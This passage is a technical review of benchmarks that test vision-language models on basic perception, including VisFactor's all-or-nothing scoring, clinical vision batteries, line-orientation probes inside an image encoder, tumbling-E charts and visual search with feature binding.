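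The paper versions of these tests measure speed. The 1963 edition allowed two minutes for 200 hidden patterns, or 0.6 seconds each, and three minutes for 20 map routes. French and colleagues describe the hidden patterns as easy items under time pressure. VisFactor scores only accuracy, so it does not measure how many items a test-taker finishes in the time allowed, which accounts for much of the difference between people's scores on the paper version.

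Showing one candidate at a time also changes the decision in Identical Pictures. A person who sees all five pictures can choose the best match, but a model that sees only one has to decide how close a match must be to count as "exactly the same". A model could always rate the correct picture as the most similar and still reject all five because its standard is too strict. It would then get full marks on the paper version and none on VisFactor.

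### How the scoring works

VisFactor has 808 items made up of 3,046 queries. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers all of that item's queries correctly.

In seven tests, including Identical Pictures and Choosing a Path, each five-option question becomes five yes-or-no queries, one per option. Flipping a coin for each query gets all five right 3.13% of the time (0.5⁵), compared with 20% for picking one of five options at random.

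Hidden Patterns already consists of yes-or-no questions, so Huang and colleagues group its 400 queries into 80 sets of five, again with a chance level of 3.13%. Card Rotations, in which the model judges whether a shape is a rotated copy of another or a mirror image, has sets of eight, so its chance level is 0.5⁸, or 0.39%.

VisFactor adds reversed questions to three tests that ask whether two pictures match. In Cube Comparisons, the model judges four statements about the same pair of cubes: that the first is a view of the second, that the second is a view of the first, and the negation of each. It must judge all four correctly to score, so the chance level is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Two of the statements are always true, so a model that gives the same answer every time scores zero. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave the same answer every time on all three tests and scored zero.

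In Map Planning, the model has to find the building twice, the second time with start and end swapped. The shortest route stays the same, so the answer should too. The chance of guessing correctly both times is one in a hundred, compared with one in ten for a single guess. Five tests kept their format because random answers already scored below 5%. Across all 20 tests, the changes lower the average chance level from 22.47% to 2.89%.

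These figures assume that each query is guessed independently. If a model instead guesses once whether two cubes match and judges all four statements consistently with that guess, it gets all four right half the time, which raises its chance level on Cube Comparisons from 6.25% to 50%.

Some models seem to guess while keeping their answers consistent. Five of the 39 gave the same answer to a statement and its negation in fewer than 5% of cases, but they scored between 47.6% and 61.9% on the test, compared with 98.3% for students. On 42 items, a consistent guesser would score between 35% and 65% about 95% of the time. One of the five, GPT-5.5, scored 57.1%. Huang and colleagues treat its rare contradictions as a sign that its gains are genuine, but it could be guessing consistently on this test.

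### What a middling score means

The rule that removes lucky guesses also magnifies the effect of occasional mistakes. If a model answers each query correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets credit for an item of *k* queries with probability *p*ᵏ.

| Single queries correct | Credit on two-query items | Credit on five-query items | Credit on eight-query items |
|---|---|---|---|
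| 80% | 64% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 92% |

One of the paper's main arguments uses the results from Identical Pictures, on which most models scored between 30% and 60%. Huang and colleagues reason that people either can do such an easy task and score almost perfectly, or can't do it and score at chance. They take the models' intermediate scores as evidence that the models lack genuine reasoning abilities, at least on these tests.

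If errors are independent, however, scores of 30% to 60% on five-query items correspond to getting 79% to 90% of single comparisons right, and the students' 91.7% corresponds to about 98%. The models would then misjudge between one comparison in ten and one in five, and the students one in fifty. That gap is large, but the models' ability looks unreliable rather than missing. The students also had middling scores on some tests, such as 56.7% on Hidden Patterns and 55.0% on Choosing a Path, which do not show that they cannot see patterns or follow lines.

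The calculation depends on how errors are distributed across items. A model that answers "no" to every query in Identical Pictures is right 80% of the time, because four of the five candidates are wrong, but it never gets credit for an item. A model that gets every query wrong on a fifth of the items and every query right on the rest also answers 80% of queries correctly, but it scores 80%. The paper doesn't report single-query accuracy for Identical Pictures, so the pattern of errors behind those scores is unknown. It does report single-query accuracy for Card Rotations, so the prediction can be checked there.

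| Model | Single judgements correct (%) | Predicted score on sets of eight (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.1 | 36 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 20 | 25 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 80.0 | 17 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 76.9 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1 | 1 | 0 |

The test has only 20 sets, so each set is worth 5 points, and the predicted scores are off by fewer than three sets in every row. GPT-5.5 and Qwen-3.5-Plus exceeded their predicted scores by the most, probably because their mistakes cluster on a few difficult cards.

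The same table shows how all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate progress. On single judgements, where guessing gets 50% right, GPT-5.2 scored 61% and GPT-5.5, released four months later, scored 88%. Under the official all-or-nothing scoring, they got 0% and 50%.

### Scores of students and models

The human baseline comes from 31 university students, who had the same instructions and scoring as the models. Huang and colleagues sampled 20 items per test and had three students answer each question. The students averaged 78.8% over the 20 tests. Each model took the tests once, without worked examples or external tools. GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models with 55.9%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 54.0%. The table compares these two models with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that averaged 21.3%.

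| Test | Chance | Students | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Patterns | 3.1 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 81.2 | 7.5 |
| Identical Pictures | 3.1 | 91.7 | 39.6 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| Map Planning | 1.0 | 96.7 | 87.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 |
| Choosing a Path | 3.1 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's results are more mixed than its claim that people outperform the models on nearly every test except one that relies on word knowledge. Both leading models beat the students on Hidden Patterns, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat them at working out where the holes appear in a folded and punched sheet of paper (80.0% against 63.3%). On Identical Pictures, which Huang and colleagues call the easiest test in the benchmark, the two newest models in the table did worse than GPT-4.1.

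Scores on the two route-finding tests differ even more. GPT-5.5 nearly matched the students on Map Planning, where no other model got past 35%. On Choosing a Path, it scored zero, and the best of all 39 models reached 15.6%. Huang and colleagues observed that models could not distinguish lines that merely cross from lines that join at a marked dot. A street grid may also be easier to describe in words than a tangle of wires, but the paper doesn't test this.

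Through most of 2025, newer or larger models did not reliably score higher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.4%, below the 25.2% of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, which gave constant answers, scored 10.9%, less than a sister model under half its size. GPT-5.1 then reached 30.2% in November 2025, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, announced six days later, reached 45.8%. In 2026, models from Alibaba and ByteDance scored around 40%.

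Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to AI companies' growing interest in basic visual abilities in 2026. They offer no evidence about how the companies trained these models, and the rise began in 2025. Not every company shared in it, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, scored 24.7%.

GPT-5.1's average rose with more reasoning, from 19.9% with none to 26.3% at the low setting and 30.2% at the high one. But almost half of the total gain came from one test, Diagramming Relationships, where its score rose from 3.3% to 96.7%. In that test, the model judges whether a drawing of circles correctly shows how groups such as desks, furniture and pencils overlap, so the score depends more on knowing the words than on looking carefully. Scores rose by 5 points on Hidden Patterns, 6 on Identical Pictures and 2.5 on Map Planning.

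Telling three older models without built-in reasoning to think step by step changed the average score by less than 1.5 points. Their longer answers were more often wrong, with correlations between length and correctness of −0.18 to −0.35. Harder items may have prompted longer answers, so this doesn't show that reasoning at length caused the errors.

### New items at three levels of difficulty

The original tests have a finite number of items, which could end up in a model's training data because the file Huang and colleagues scanned them from is publicly accessible. For 12 of the tests, they wrote programs that generate new items and their answers. The Map Planning program draws a grid of streets, blocks a chosen share of them, places the buildings, and tries pairs of start and end points until it finds a pair with exactly one shortest route between them. A larger grid is meant to make the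 item harder.

GPT-5.5 averaged 73.6% on the easy sets, 60.4% on the normal sets, which use the original tests' settings, and 50.4% on the hard sets. Difficulty affected some tests much more than others. On Hidden Figures, a harder relative of Hidden Patterns, the score fell from 93.8% to 25.0% and then to 6.3%. On Map Planning it fell only from 100% to 95.0% and then to 92.5%, and on Hidden Patterns it never dropped below 98.8%.

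GPT-5.5 had scored 70.0% on the original Hidden Patterns. The generated version is evidently easier despite its matching settings, perhaps because computer-drawn lines are cleaner than scanned ones or because the patterns are less confusing. The paper reports no human scores on the generated items, so the students' results can't serve as a baseline for them.

### Recognising pictures or naming them

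Nearly all the models had perfect or almost perfect scores on the Picture-Number Test. The test-taker sees 21 pictures of common objects, each with a number, and then has to give the number that belongs to one of them. This tests memory in people, but a model still has the first image in its input when the question comes, so it only has to find the matching picture.

Huang and colleagues suspected that models do this by naming the objects, for example by linking "chair" to 47. To test this, they replaced the objects with abstract line figures on a 3 × 3 grid and varied the number of pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

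| Model | Objects, 10 pairs | Objects, 80 pairs | Line figures, 10 pairs | Line figures, 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.5 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.6 | 85.7 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 97.6 | 73.8 | 83.3 | 7.1 |

Accuracy stayed high for strange but nameable pictures, such as a horse on the moon, so unfamiliarity is less likely to have been the problem. The results fit the naming explanation, but also a simpler one based on appearance. Eighty figures built from the same few lines look much more alike than 80 everyday objects, so a model that compared only how they look would also confuse them more often. Pictures that are easy to name but look similar, such as 80 different chairs, would help separate the two explanations.

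The Copying Test provides more direct evidence of a visual problem. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the starting point and the direction of each line as text, it found the final dot every time, but from the images it succeeded in only 6.2% of cases. The text version reduces the task to adding coordinates, which GPT-4o could clearly do. GPT-5.5 has since reached 90.6% from the images.

The researchers traced the older models' failures on this test to small visual errors. On generated items, the models located the starting dot 92% of the time when its marker was large and 68% when it was small. They also tended to round the angles of slanted lines to the nearest multiple of 45 degrees, and did so for all 20 lines they were given at other angles, such as one that rises one step for every two across.

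## Line orientation in a clinical battery and inside the image encoder

The older models that rounded slanted lines to 45 degrees in VisFactor may have failed to register the exact angle, or they may have registered it but failed to report it, and a score can't distinguish the two. Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs, vision scientists at the University of Auckland, began by giving three models many short tests, as a neurologist would with a puzzling patient, and looked at which visual abilities failed together.

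### Fifty-one tests of sight

Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the results in 2026. Of the 51 tests, 29 come from batteries for assessing patients, and 22 use a toolbox called MindSet: Vision, which generates pictures modelled on well-known perception experiments. The tests have four answer formats:

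- In a naming task, the model says what a picture shows. With no options to choose from, guessing earns almost nothing.
- In a match-to-sample task, the model picks which of two or three pictures best matches a target, so the chance level is 50% or 33%.
- In a same-different task, the model decides whether two things share a property, such as length.
- In a yes/no task, the model decides whether a statement about one picture is true.

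The researchers sent each trial as a separate request, so no answer could influence the next. They told the models to commit to an answer even when unsure, and counted evasive replies as wrong.

The task closest to Benton's test is the only one with yes/no answers. It comes from the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery, a set of tests for patients who have trouble recognising what they see, and involves judging whether two lines are parallel. Tangtartharakul and Storrs redrew its 30 pairs of lines at the original angles, with each line 200 pixels long on a 512 by 512 pixel canvas, so small drawings are less likely to explain errors here than in some other tests. Unlike in SPACE, the model doesn't have to consult a numbered fan or convert an angle into a pair of labels.

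Two other tests depend on direction. In one, the model sees 40 pairs of circles, each with a 20-pixel gap in its outline, and judges whether the gaps are in the same place. In the other, the model matches dot textures by orientation in five trials.

For 24 of the 51 tests, the researchers took the scores of healthy adults from the published batteries. For the rest, they recruited 60 people aged 18 to 63 online, who worked through the tests in two sessions of about 50 minutes. A model's result on each test then becomes a distance from the human average:

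z = (model's score − healthy mean) / standard deviation of healthy scores

A *z*-score below −2 counts as a clinically significant impairment. One test had no published standard deviation, which left 50 tests to score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each impaired on 18 of them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. If healthy scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% fall below this cutoff, so a healthy person would fall below it on about one of the 50 tests on average.

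The models had trouble with similar tests. Across the 51 tests, the correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.79. All three did well at naming objects from outlines and silhouettes, where on average they slightly outperformed people. Relative to people, they did much worse at comparing lengths, sizes and orientations, and worse still on tests with shapes that overlap or hide one another.

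That comparison doesn't isolate orientation. Its "simple element" group contains seven tests with 180 trials in total, and three of the seven tests involve only length or size. The answer formats also differ between groups. Most naming tasks test object recognition, while nearly all the simple-element tests require comparing two or more things. A model that is bad at comparing would produce much the same profile as one that is bad at seeing lines.

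One pair of tests avoids this problem. The models named triplets of letters or simple shapes as well as people did when the items were separate, but considerably less well when the same kinds of items overlapped. Both tests use the same format and vocabulary, so the added difficulty must come from separating the outlines.

### What a clinical cut-off means for a model

The model's low score shows only that it did worse on this test than nearly all healthy adults. A clinician would read such a score as a sign of lost ability, but the model never belonged to the healthy population and has not lost any ability.

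The cut-off depends on how much people's scores vary. Suppose healthy adults average 98% on one test with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 80% on another with a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 95% on the first test counts as impaired, but one that scores 61% on the second does not. The rule identifies scores that would be unusual for a person, which may matter little to someone who wants to know how often the model will be wrong.

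The cut-off can also fall close to chance. If healthy people averaged 25 out of 30 on the parallel-lines test with a standard deviation of 2.5, the cut-off would be 20. Someone guessing at random would score at least 20 about one time in 20 and count as unimpaired. Someone who judged 70% of such pairs correctly in the long run would score below 20 in about a quarter of attempts. The problem is worse in the 11 tests with only five trials, where a single mistake lowers the score by 20 percentage points. A count of 16 or 18 impaired tests is too large to be explained by chance, but the result of any one short test is weak evidence.

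The pattern of impairments is easier to defend than the individual verdicts. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, Storrs says that a person with these scores would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow damage to the visual cortex. Most people with this condition also struggle to recognise objects, but the models recognised objects well. Case reports describe people who recognise real objects but not simple geometric shapes, though Storrs calls that pattern "incredibly rare". Its rarity is a reason to doubt that human diagnoses apply to the models, because good object recognition is fair evidence of intact simpler vision in people but was not in these models.

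Storrs suggests that the cause may be the training data, which contain many named objects but few captions that describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. With so few of these captions, the image encoder might never learn to preserve angles, or the language model might never learn to describe the angles that the encoder preserves. Tangtartharakul and Storrs could not test which of these had happened because they used commercial models whose internals they could not inspect.

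### Reading the angle out of the encoder

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, a November 2026 study by the biologist Eiji Watanabe and four colleagues, looked inside a model. It used a picture that Watanabe had published in 2018. In the picture, a short line segment, tilted 23.5 degrees from the horizontal, sits inside a circle at the lower left, and eleven dots run down the right edge. If the segment were extended, it would hit the topmost dot, but the space between them is empty.

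The researchers asked 131 people online which dot the line would hit, once counting from the top and once from the bottom. They put the same two questions to five models in separate conversations, and told the models not to measure with software. The two answers combine into an index that runs from 0 for the correct dot to 10 for the dot at the opposite end:

index = ((answer from top − 1) + (11 − answer from bottom)) / 2

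The table gives the averages, together with the values that random answers would produce.

| Test-taker | Dot from top | Dot from bottom | Sum of the two | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 11.01 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 10.62 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 9.66 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 8.27 | 5.17 |
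| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 12.08 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 10.52 | 7.78 |
| Random guessing | 6 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

Only 6 of the 131 people chose the top dot when counting from the top, and the models did so in 2 of 299 trials. Watanabe and colleagues relate the human error to an older finding that people see nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they are. They conclude that the models share this bias, perhaps because the models learned from descriptions written by people who have it. Memory of this illusion probably doesn't explain the models' answers. In 80 attempts, four models never named the picture correctly, although Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three classic illusions every time.

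The behavioural evidence for a shared bias is weak, however, because the correct dot is at the top of the column. No answer can be too high, so every mistake goes in the "human" direction. A test-taker who guessed at random or always chose a dot near the middle would have an index of about 5, and three of the five models are within 0.2 of that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a dot about fourth from the top in one conversation and about fourth from the bottom in the other, so its answers hardly describe a single line. GPT-5.5 Instant is the exception, since it placed the line well below the middle both times. Watanabe and colleagues recommend a follow-up in which the correct dot is in the middle of the column.

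The more informative part of the study concerns the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The researchers generated 68 similar pictures, with 17 different angles in four variants each, and recorded the vector **h** that the image encoder produced for each picture. They then fitted a linear probe, which estimates the angle as a weighted sum of the vector's entries:

estimated angle = **w** · **h** + *b*

Ridge regression fits the weights **w** and the constant *b* by making the squared errors small, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from overfitting the pictures. To test the probe, the researchers fitted it on 67 pictures and used it to estimate the angle in the one left out, repeating this for each of the 68 pictures.

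The average error was 2.23 degrees at the end of the encoder and 2.43 degrees in the vectors that the language model receives, after a connecting layer has merged neighbouring patches. A similar probe estimated which dot the line would hit with an average error of 0.71 dots. The model's own answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 when it counted from the bottom, about six to eight times the probe's error.

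*Fine-Tuning VLM for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence* (2026) cites human thresholds of 2 to 5 degrees for telling two angles apart, and 0.15 to 0.5 degrees for the orientation of sharp, high-contrast lines under controlled conditions. If the probe's errors follow a normal distribution, its average error of 2.23 degrees corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees. Comparing two of its estimates would then put lines 2.7 degrees apart in the right order about three times in four. The probe is several times less precise about orientation than a person can be under ideal conditions.

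### Where the error arises, and what a probe leaves open

These results suggest that this model's wrong dots on this picture probably come from an error after the encoder. Information about the angle reaches the language model, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it.

The factor of six to eight is less solid than that conclusion. The probe's error is an average over 68 pictures, while the model's error comes from a single picture with the answer at the end of the row. The probe also learned from 67 labelled examples, while the model had none. Each angle occurs in four variants, so when the researchers held one out, the other three stayed in the training set, and the probe may have relied partly on those near-copies. A stricter test would hold out all four pictures with a given angle.

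A successful probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The researchers fitted the probe's weights using the correct angles, and the language model may have no corresponding way of turning those vectors into a dot number. A failed probe wouldn't prove that the angle is missing, because it could be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

Watanabe and colleagues therefore followed the answer through the language model's 64 layers. They used the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it came from the final layer. They started the answer with "The line would hit the" and tracked the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 for the next word. Around layers 35 to 45, the correct digit, 1, led with a probability of 0.40 to 0.50. By the last layer it had dropped to 0.04, and 5 led with 0.29. When the answer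 started with "The topmost dot is the" instead, 1 kept its lead and finished at 0.94.

The researchers interpret this as later layers overwriting a correct answer whenever the text calls for a visual judgement. This is plausible, but they used only one picture, and its correct answer was dot 1. The model could favour the digit 1 in its middle layers for an unrelated reason, such as 1 being a common number after such words. The two explanations would predict different digits for a picture whose correct answer was dot 7.

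Changing the instructions had little effect unless they hinted at or stated the answer. In the control condition, the model's average choice was dot 5.45 from the top. Telling it that the picture contained an illusion, asking it to ignore prior knowledge or having it describe the slope first left the average between 5.10 and 5.35. A hint that such lines usually end near the top lowered the average to 4.20, and stating the correct answer lowered it to 1.35. None of 390 introductory texts, including ones that cast the model as an architect or a savanna hunter, moved the average below that of the plain question. A fixed preference for the middle dots would also persist through all these changes, so the stability is not specific evidence of a human-like illusion. It does suggest that better wording alone would not have corrected this model's answers.

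### One direction read perfectly, another never

Extending a line to a distant dot requires more than reading the line's direction. The tumbling E eye chart comes closer to a pure orientation test. Each symbol is a capital E whose open side faces right, left, up or down, and the patient reports which. Opticians use the chart with children and with people who do not read Roman letters.

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, gave such charts to four chat services (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok). Six charts each held 61 Es in 11 rows. Four of these had all the Es facing one way, with a different direction on each chart, and the other two mixed the directions. A seventh chart, with ordinary letters, checked whether the models would report directions where none applied. Up to three people uploaded the charts by hand and recorded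 the answers. They used the services' default "Fast" mode and an extended "Thinking" mode, and collected 50,420 judgements of single letters.

The table compares overall accuracy with accuracy on the chart of upward-facing Es, in per cent.

| Model | Mode | All directions | Upward chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Fast | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT | Thinking | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| Grok | Fast | 64.1 | 64.3 |
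| Grok | Thinking | 96.6 | 100 |
| Claude | Fast | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude | Thinking | 78.9 | 35.1 |
| Gemini | Fast | 43.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | Thinking | 64.4 | 6.8 |

Claude's accuracy varied sharply with direction, so its 76.3% should not be read as a moderate ability to judge direction. In the same mode, it read the downward chart without error and the leftward one with 99.5% accuracy, but got every letter of the upward chart wrong, usually calling it "down". Gemini in Fast mode read the rightward chart well but scored 11.0%, 0.0% and 1.4% on the other three uniform charts. Its average over the four is between 25% and 28%, about what a person would get by answering "right" every time.

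Repeating the question doesn't expose this kind of failure. In Fast mode, the four models gave all 61 letters of a uniform chart the same label in 96% to 100% of trials, whether or not the label was correct. A developer who judged quality by consistency would have missed Gemini's errors.

This uniformity also makes the study's error margins unreliable. Wasif and colleagues treat each letter as a separate observation and so report Gemini's 43.0% with a margin of about 1 percentage point. But if a model gives every letter on a chart the same label, the 61 letters amount to one observation. Each combination of model and mode had at most 150 trials, and 150 would give a margin of about 8 points. The contrast between 0% and 100% is far too large for this to matter, but GPT's small decline in Thinking mode may be noise.

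Claude can apparently recognise an upward E when the chart also contains letters facing other ways. It scored 98.7% on the mixed charts in Fast mode, and if about a quarter of their letters faced up, a model that always misread those would have scored no more than 75%. Claude failed when all the letters were alike, possibly because a row of upward Es resembles a row of Ws, a downward row resembles Ms, and nothing else in the picture shows how the letter would look in another position.

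Scores also depended on how the model was accessed. When the prompt included a rule for working out the direction from the position of the E's spine, Claude scored 98.6% through the programming interface but 71.7% in the chat service's Fast mode, and nearly all the difference came from the upward chart. Wasif and colleagues warn from this that results from one interface do not transfer to another. Their figures without the rule also support the warning, but there Claude did better in chat. Its chat score works out at about 80%, compared with 50.1% through the programming interface. The rule raised Grok's Fast score by 24.9 points and lowered Claude's and Gemini's chat scores by about 8.

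The researchers did not always record which version of a model had answered, and the API results came from an earlier evaluation, so some of these differences may be due to model version. The scores can't be used to rank the four companies' current models, but they do show that an average over directions is not very informative.

### Comparing angles and estimating them in 2026

Later measurements with named model versions suggest that models have become better at comparing angles, although mistakes remain common. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (October 2026) had five models rank the angles in each picture by size, with and without added shading. The score is the share of pairs that a model put in the right order, so random rankings score 50% on average. The table includes the share of angles that a model ranked as if it had read them from the wrong side, which is about 48% for random rankings.

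| Model | Pairs in order, plain (%) | Pairs in order, shaded (%) | Wrong side, plain (%) | Wrong side, shaded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.5 | 90.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.1 | 80.5 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.4 | 85.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.2 | 76.1 | 23.9 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 59.7 | 68.0 | 31.6 | 27.9 |

Shading roughly halved the wrong-side readings of Gemini and InternVL and raised their accuracy by 9 and 7 points. Some of their errors on the plain pictures therefore probably came from ranking the wrong angle, much as a solver of SPACE's line items can measure the wrong one of two angles. GPT-5.4-mini gained almost nothing from the shading, so its errors need another explanation. The difficulty is specific to angles, since the same models put between 91% and 97% of pairs in the right order when they ranked sizes without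 any help.

The Qwen figures need some caution because the scores count only valid rankings, and Qwen produced a valid ranking for both versions of just 95 scenes, compared with 200 for Claude. The list also includes smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI and Google, so it is weak evidence of what those companies' best models could do.

Estimating an angle in degrees seems to be harder for models than comparing two angles. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on how steeply a textured surface slants away from the viewer. The 400 pictures covered 200 different slants, but each model's answers clustered on a few values. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, answered −45 degrees for 301 of the pictures. No model's estimates accounted for more than 16% of the variation in the true slant. The contrast with Claude's 88.5% on rankings can't be due to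 the answer format alone, because judging depth from texture is a different problem from reading a line on a flat page.

Another result suggests that a preference for certain numbers can come from the language model alone. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested three small open-weight models on how far an object had turned. At least 91.8% of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, and that share was as high or higher when the models received only the text of the question.

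## Visual search scored by accuracy as displays grow

Since a model's one-word answer has no meaningful reaction time, experimenters keep the question fixed, add distractors and plot accuracy against set size, the number of items in the display. Accuracy stays level if set size doesn't matter, as in human feature search, and falls if added items make the task harder, though the plot doesn't show why they do.

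Psychologists have long measured both response time and error rate in visual search. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* describes two almost separate literatures, one following Treisman and Gelade, in which people avoid errors at the expense of time, and another that studies how error rates vary. Error rates have not settled how human search works. *The temporal dynamics of visual search* (McElree and Carrasco, 1999) uses the time course of detection to argue that people process both feature and conjunction displays in parallel. The study has become a precedent for scoring models by accuracy, including in work that draws the opposite conclusion about people.

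### Green Ls and the binding problem

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4v, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini Ultra 1.5, none of which is a reasoning model. Each display had 4 to 50 distractors, and half also had a target. In the 2D feature displays, the model looked for a green circle among red circles. In the 2D conjunction displays, it looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. In the rendered 3D versions, the target was a red sphere, shown among green spheres in the feature displays and among green spheres and red cubes in the conjunction displays. There were 1,000 images of each type. The prompt asked the model to describe each shape and then answer true or false.

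All four models had perfect accuracy on the feature displays at every set size. On the conjunction displays, they scored about 90% with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as more objects were added, in both 2D and 3D.

Campbell and colleagues explain the drop by the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping each object's properties together when many objects share one representation. A system that registered only which colours and shapes occur in a picture would register red, green, L and T for a display of red Ls and green Ts. Adding a green L would change nothing, so the system couldn't tell whether the target was there. In the feature display, registering green is enough to detect the target. People get around the problem by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer quickly, they sometimes report illusory conjunctions, such as a red square in a picture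 of a green square and a red circle.

A network could avoid the problem by having a code for every combination, but it would need many more codes. For the 15 colours and 15 shapes in another of the experiments, it would need 225, compared with 30 if it coded colours and shapes separately. Coding them separately also lets a system apply what it has learned about red triangles to other red things. Campbell and colleagues therefore interpret binding errors as a sign that the models have learned reusable codes for properties.

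In their most direct test of this account, the researchers ask models to list the objects in a scene. They count the scene's "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one property and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and mixing up their properties could produce a yellow X. Models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, even among scenes with the same number of objects, so crowding alone can't explain the increase.

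The other evidence is more open to alternative explanations. Models counted up to five objects well and larger numbers badly, and did best when every object had its own colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to less interference between dissimilar objects. But the prompt told the model to describe every object before giving the total, and it is easier to lose one's place in a list that repeats "red circle" twelve times. In a task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4v named all the properties correctly 85% of the time, which rose to 100% when each pair was shown as a separate picture. Separate pictures make it harder to mix up pairs, but they may also give each object a larger share of the encoder's vectors.

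The search experiment lacks a control for telling the letters apart. Finding a green L among green Ts requires distinguishing L from T, which the feature displays never require. A model that sees colours well and letter shapes badly would produce the same two curves even if it had no trouble binding colour to shape. A search for an L among Ts of the same colour would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from the letters.

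The binding account also predicts false alarms. A display of red Ls and green Ts contains both the color and the shape of a green L, so a model that mixes up properties should often report a green L that isn't there. Campbell and colleagues combine target-present and target-absent displays in one accuracy score, so their results don't distinguish false alarms from missed targets. Wick separated the two kinds of display in a similar search for a red T. GPT-4o scored 50% with 32 items and made almost no false alarms, so it must have answered "no" to nearly every display. This is hard to reconcile with a model that sees illusory targets, although interference could also make a real target harder to detect.

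### Circles, digits and shaded spheres

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked models to locate a target that was always present, rather than give a yes-or-no answer. The models either named one of four quadrants (25% accuracy by chance) or gave coordinates in a 400 by 400 pixel image. The main comparison was between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 90B, which again all lack built-in reasoning. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.2 11B were close to chance on most displays.

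For the human baseline, 90 people did one task each, 30 per task. Circle and sphere displays stayed on screen for 1.5 seconds and digit displays for 3, after which people had to guess if they hadn't found the target. The time limit means that harder searches produce more errors, as they do for the models, but it also makes human accuracy depend on the exposure time the researchers chose. How accuracy changes from one kind of display to another is therefore more informative than whether people or models scored higher.

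In the circle task, the target is a circle slightly larger than the others, with up to 49 distractors. GPT-4o found the largest targets, with a radius of 30 pixels, in 83% of trials, and adding distractors made no reliable difference. It found 25-pixel targets in 72% of trials and 22.5-pixel targets in 43%, and its accuracy fell as distractors were added, more steeply for the smaller size. People scored 96%, 88% and 59% on the same three sizes. When a target differs from the distractors in a single property, accuracy therefore stays level as distractors are added only if the difference is large enough, both for people and for GPT-4o.

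The digit task, "2 among 5", has up to 99 distractors and three versions. A 2 and a 5 drawn with straight segments are mirror images, and each digit is rotated at random, so telling them apart takes some care. In the colour version, the target has a unique colour. In the shape version, all the digits have the same colour, and the model looks for a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. In the combined version, the target might be a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s. The table gives the percentage of quadrant answers that were correct. The models' figures for the shape and combined versions are averages of the paper's results for each quadrant.

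| Version | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 98 | 85 | 68 | 55 |
| Shape | 64 | 56 | 59 | 42 |
| Shape and colour combined | 69 | 41 | 37 | 31 |

GPT-4o's accuracy in the colour version didn't change with the number of distractors (*r* = 0.017). In the shape and combined versions it fell as distractors were added, with correlations of −0.267 and −0.244. Those correlations look weak because each trial is scored only as right or wrong. If the distractor counts were spread evenly from 0 to 99, a correlation of −0.267 would correspond to a linear drop in accuracy of about 0.46 percentage points per distractor, or 45 points over the whole range.

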